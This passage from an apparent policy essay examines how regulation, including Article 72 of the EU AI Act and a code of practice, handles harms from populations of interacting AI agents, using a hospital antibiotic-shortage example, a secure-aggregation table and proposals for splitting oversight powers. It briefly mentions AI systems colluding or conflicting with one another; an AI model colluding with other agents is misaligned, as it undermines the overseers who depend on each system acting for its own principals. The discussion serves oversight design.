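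Article 72 comes closest to addressing the shortage. It requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they enter service and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. A company that supplied agents to all twenty hospitals could use this monitoring to discover that delays were growing. If twenty companies each supplied one agent, every company would have to analyse the interaction but would have almost none of the necessary data. The article does not entitle a provider to its competitors' records or require competitors to join a common test.

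Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. The code is more specific about misuse than the Act. Signatories must assess the risks that their models will help people with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and must keep assessing and reducing risks after release. The code also lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous.

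A model's provider could therefore test whether copies of its model collude. But the code concerns systemic risks, which are large in scale and come from the most capable models. An antibiotic shortage at twenty hospitals would probably not count as a systemic risk, and simple ordering software could cause that shortage without a highly capable model.

An outside auditor with full access to one company could check its tests, safeguards and incident response, but would likewise see only that company's side of each exchange with another company's agents. Liability is also hard to assign when harm comes from many actions that are each reasonable, since a court may find no decisive contributor. Reid and colleagues identify this gap but leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide whether existing law can fill it.

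### Whether regulators should assess populations of agents

Regulators could continue to assess each system separately, or they could also assess whole populations of agents. Assessing populations could reveal some hazards that separate tests cannot, such as the shortage that the twenty assessors missed because each tested only one agent.

Opponents can reply that regulators would be spending a lot on a problem that is still uncommon. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 had deliberately connected agents to one another. Population tests also go out of date quickly. If each of the twenty hospitals updates its agent four times a year, the group changes 80 times a year. Testing each updated agent alone takes 80 agent runs a year, while retesting the whole group after every change takes 1,600.

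Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build early than to add once many agents depend on its absence. This is plausible, but they give no cost estimates. A regulator could still act without testing everything. It could study the population once, set a limit such as the half-day ordering rule, and have assessors check each new agent against that limit. The 80 yearly assessments would continue, each with one added check. The regulator would need to repeat the study only if something important changed, such as the number of hospitals or the plant's capacity.

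This approach works when people can identify the shared resource and count what agents take from it. To catch hazards nobody has thought of, regulators would need to monitor populations continuously, which raises privacy concerns.

Monitoring does not always require access to each organisation's data. Suppose three hospitals want to report their total extra orders without revealing their own. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 37, A and C choose 50, and B and C choose 12, they report the following:

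| Hospital | Extra units ordered | Random numbers | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +37, +50 | 107 |
| B | 5 | −37, +12 | −20 |
| C | 0 | −50, −12 | −62 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the regulator learns the correct total and nothing else. If two of the three hospitals shared what they knew, they could work out the third's order, so the method protects larger groups better. The payment network Swift ran a trial with a similar aim in 2025, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

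A regulator that knows only the total can see that orders are rising dangerously but not who is responsible, and a hospital that reports a false figure is hard to catch. The regulator could use totals for routine monitoring and require individual records only after the total crossed a published limit, so that hospitals would give up some privacy only in an emergency.

Concentration of power is harder to deal with. A body that could observe and stop any agent could protect patients from a shortage. It could also favour a supplier, punish a critic or, if intruders took control of it, stop every hospital's orders at once. Regulators can reduce this risk by separating the powers. One body could monitor totals and another could order pauses, and each pause could expire after a few hours unless a third body renewed it. This would slow the response to a fast-moving failure, so the marketplace would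 still need an automatic limit that takes effect without waiting for a decision.
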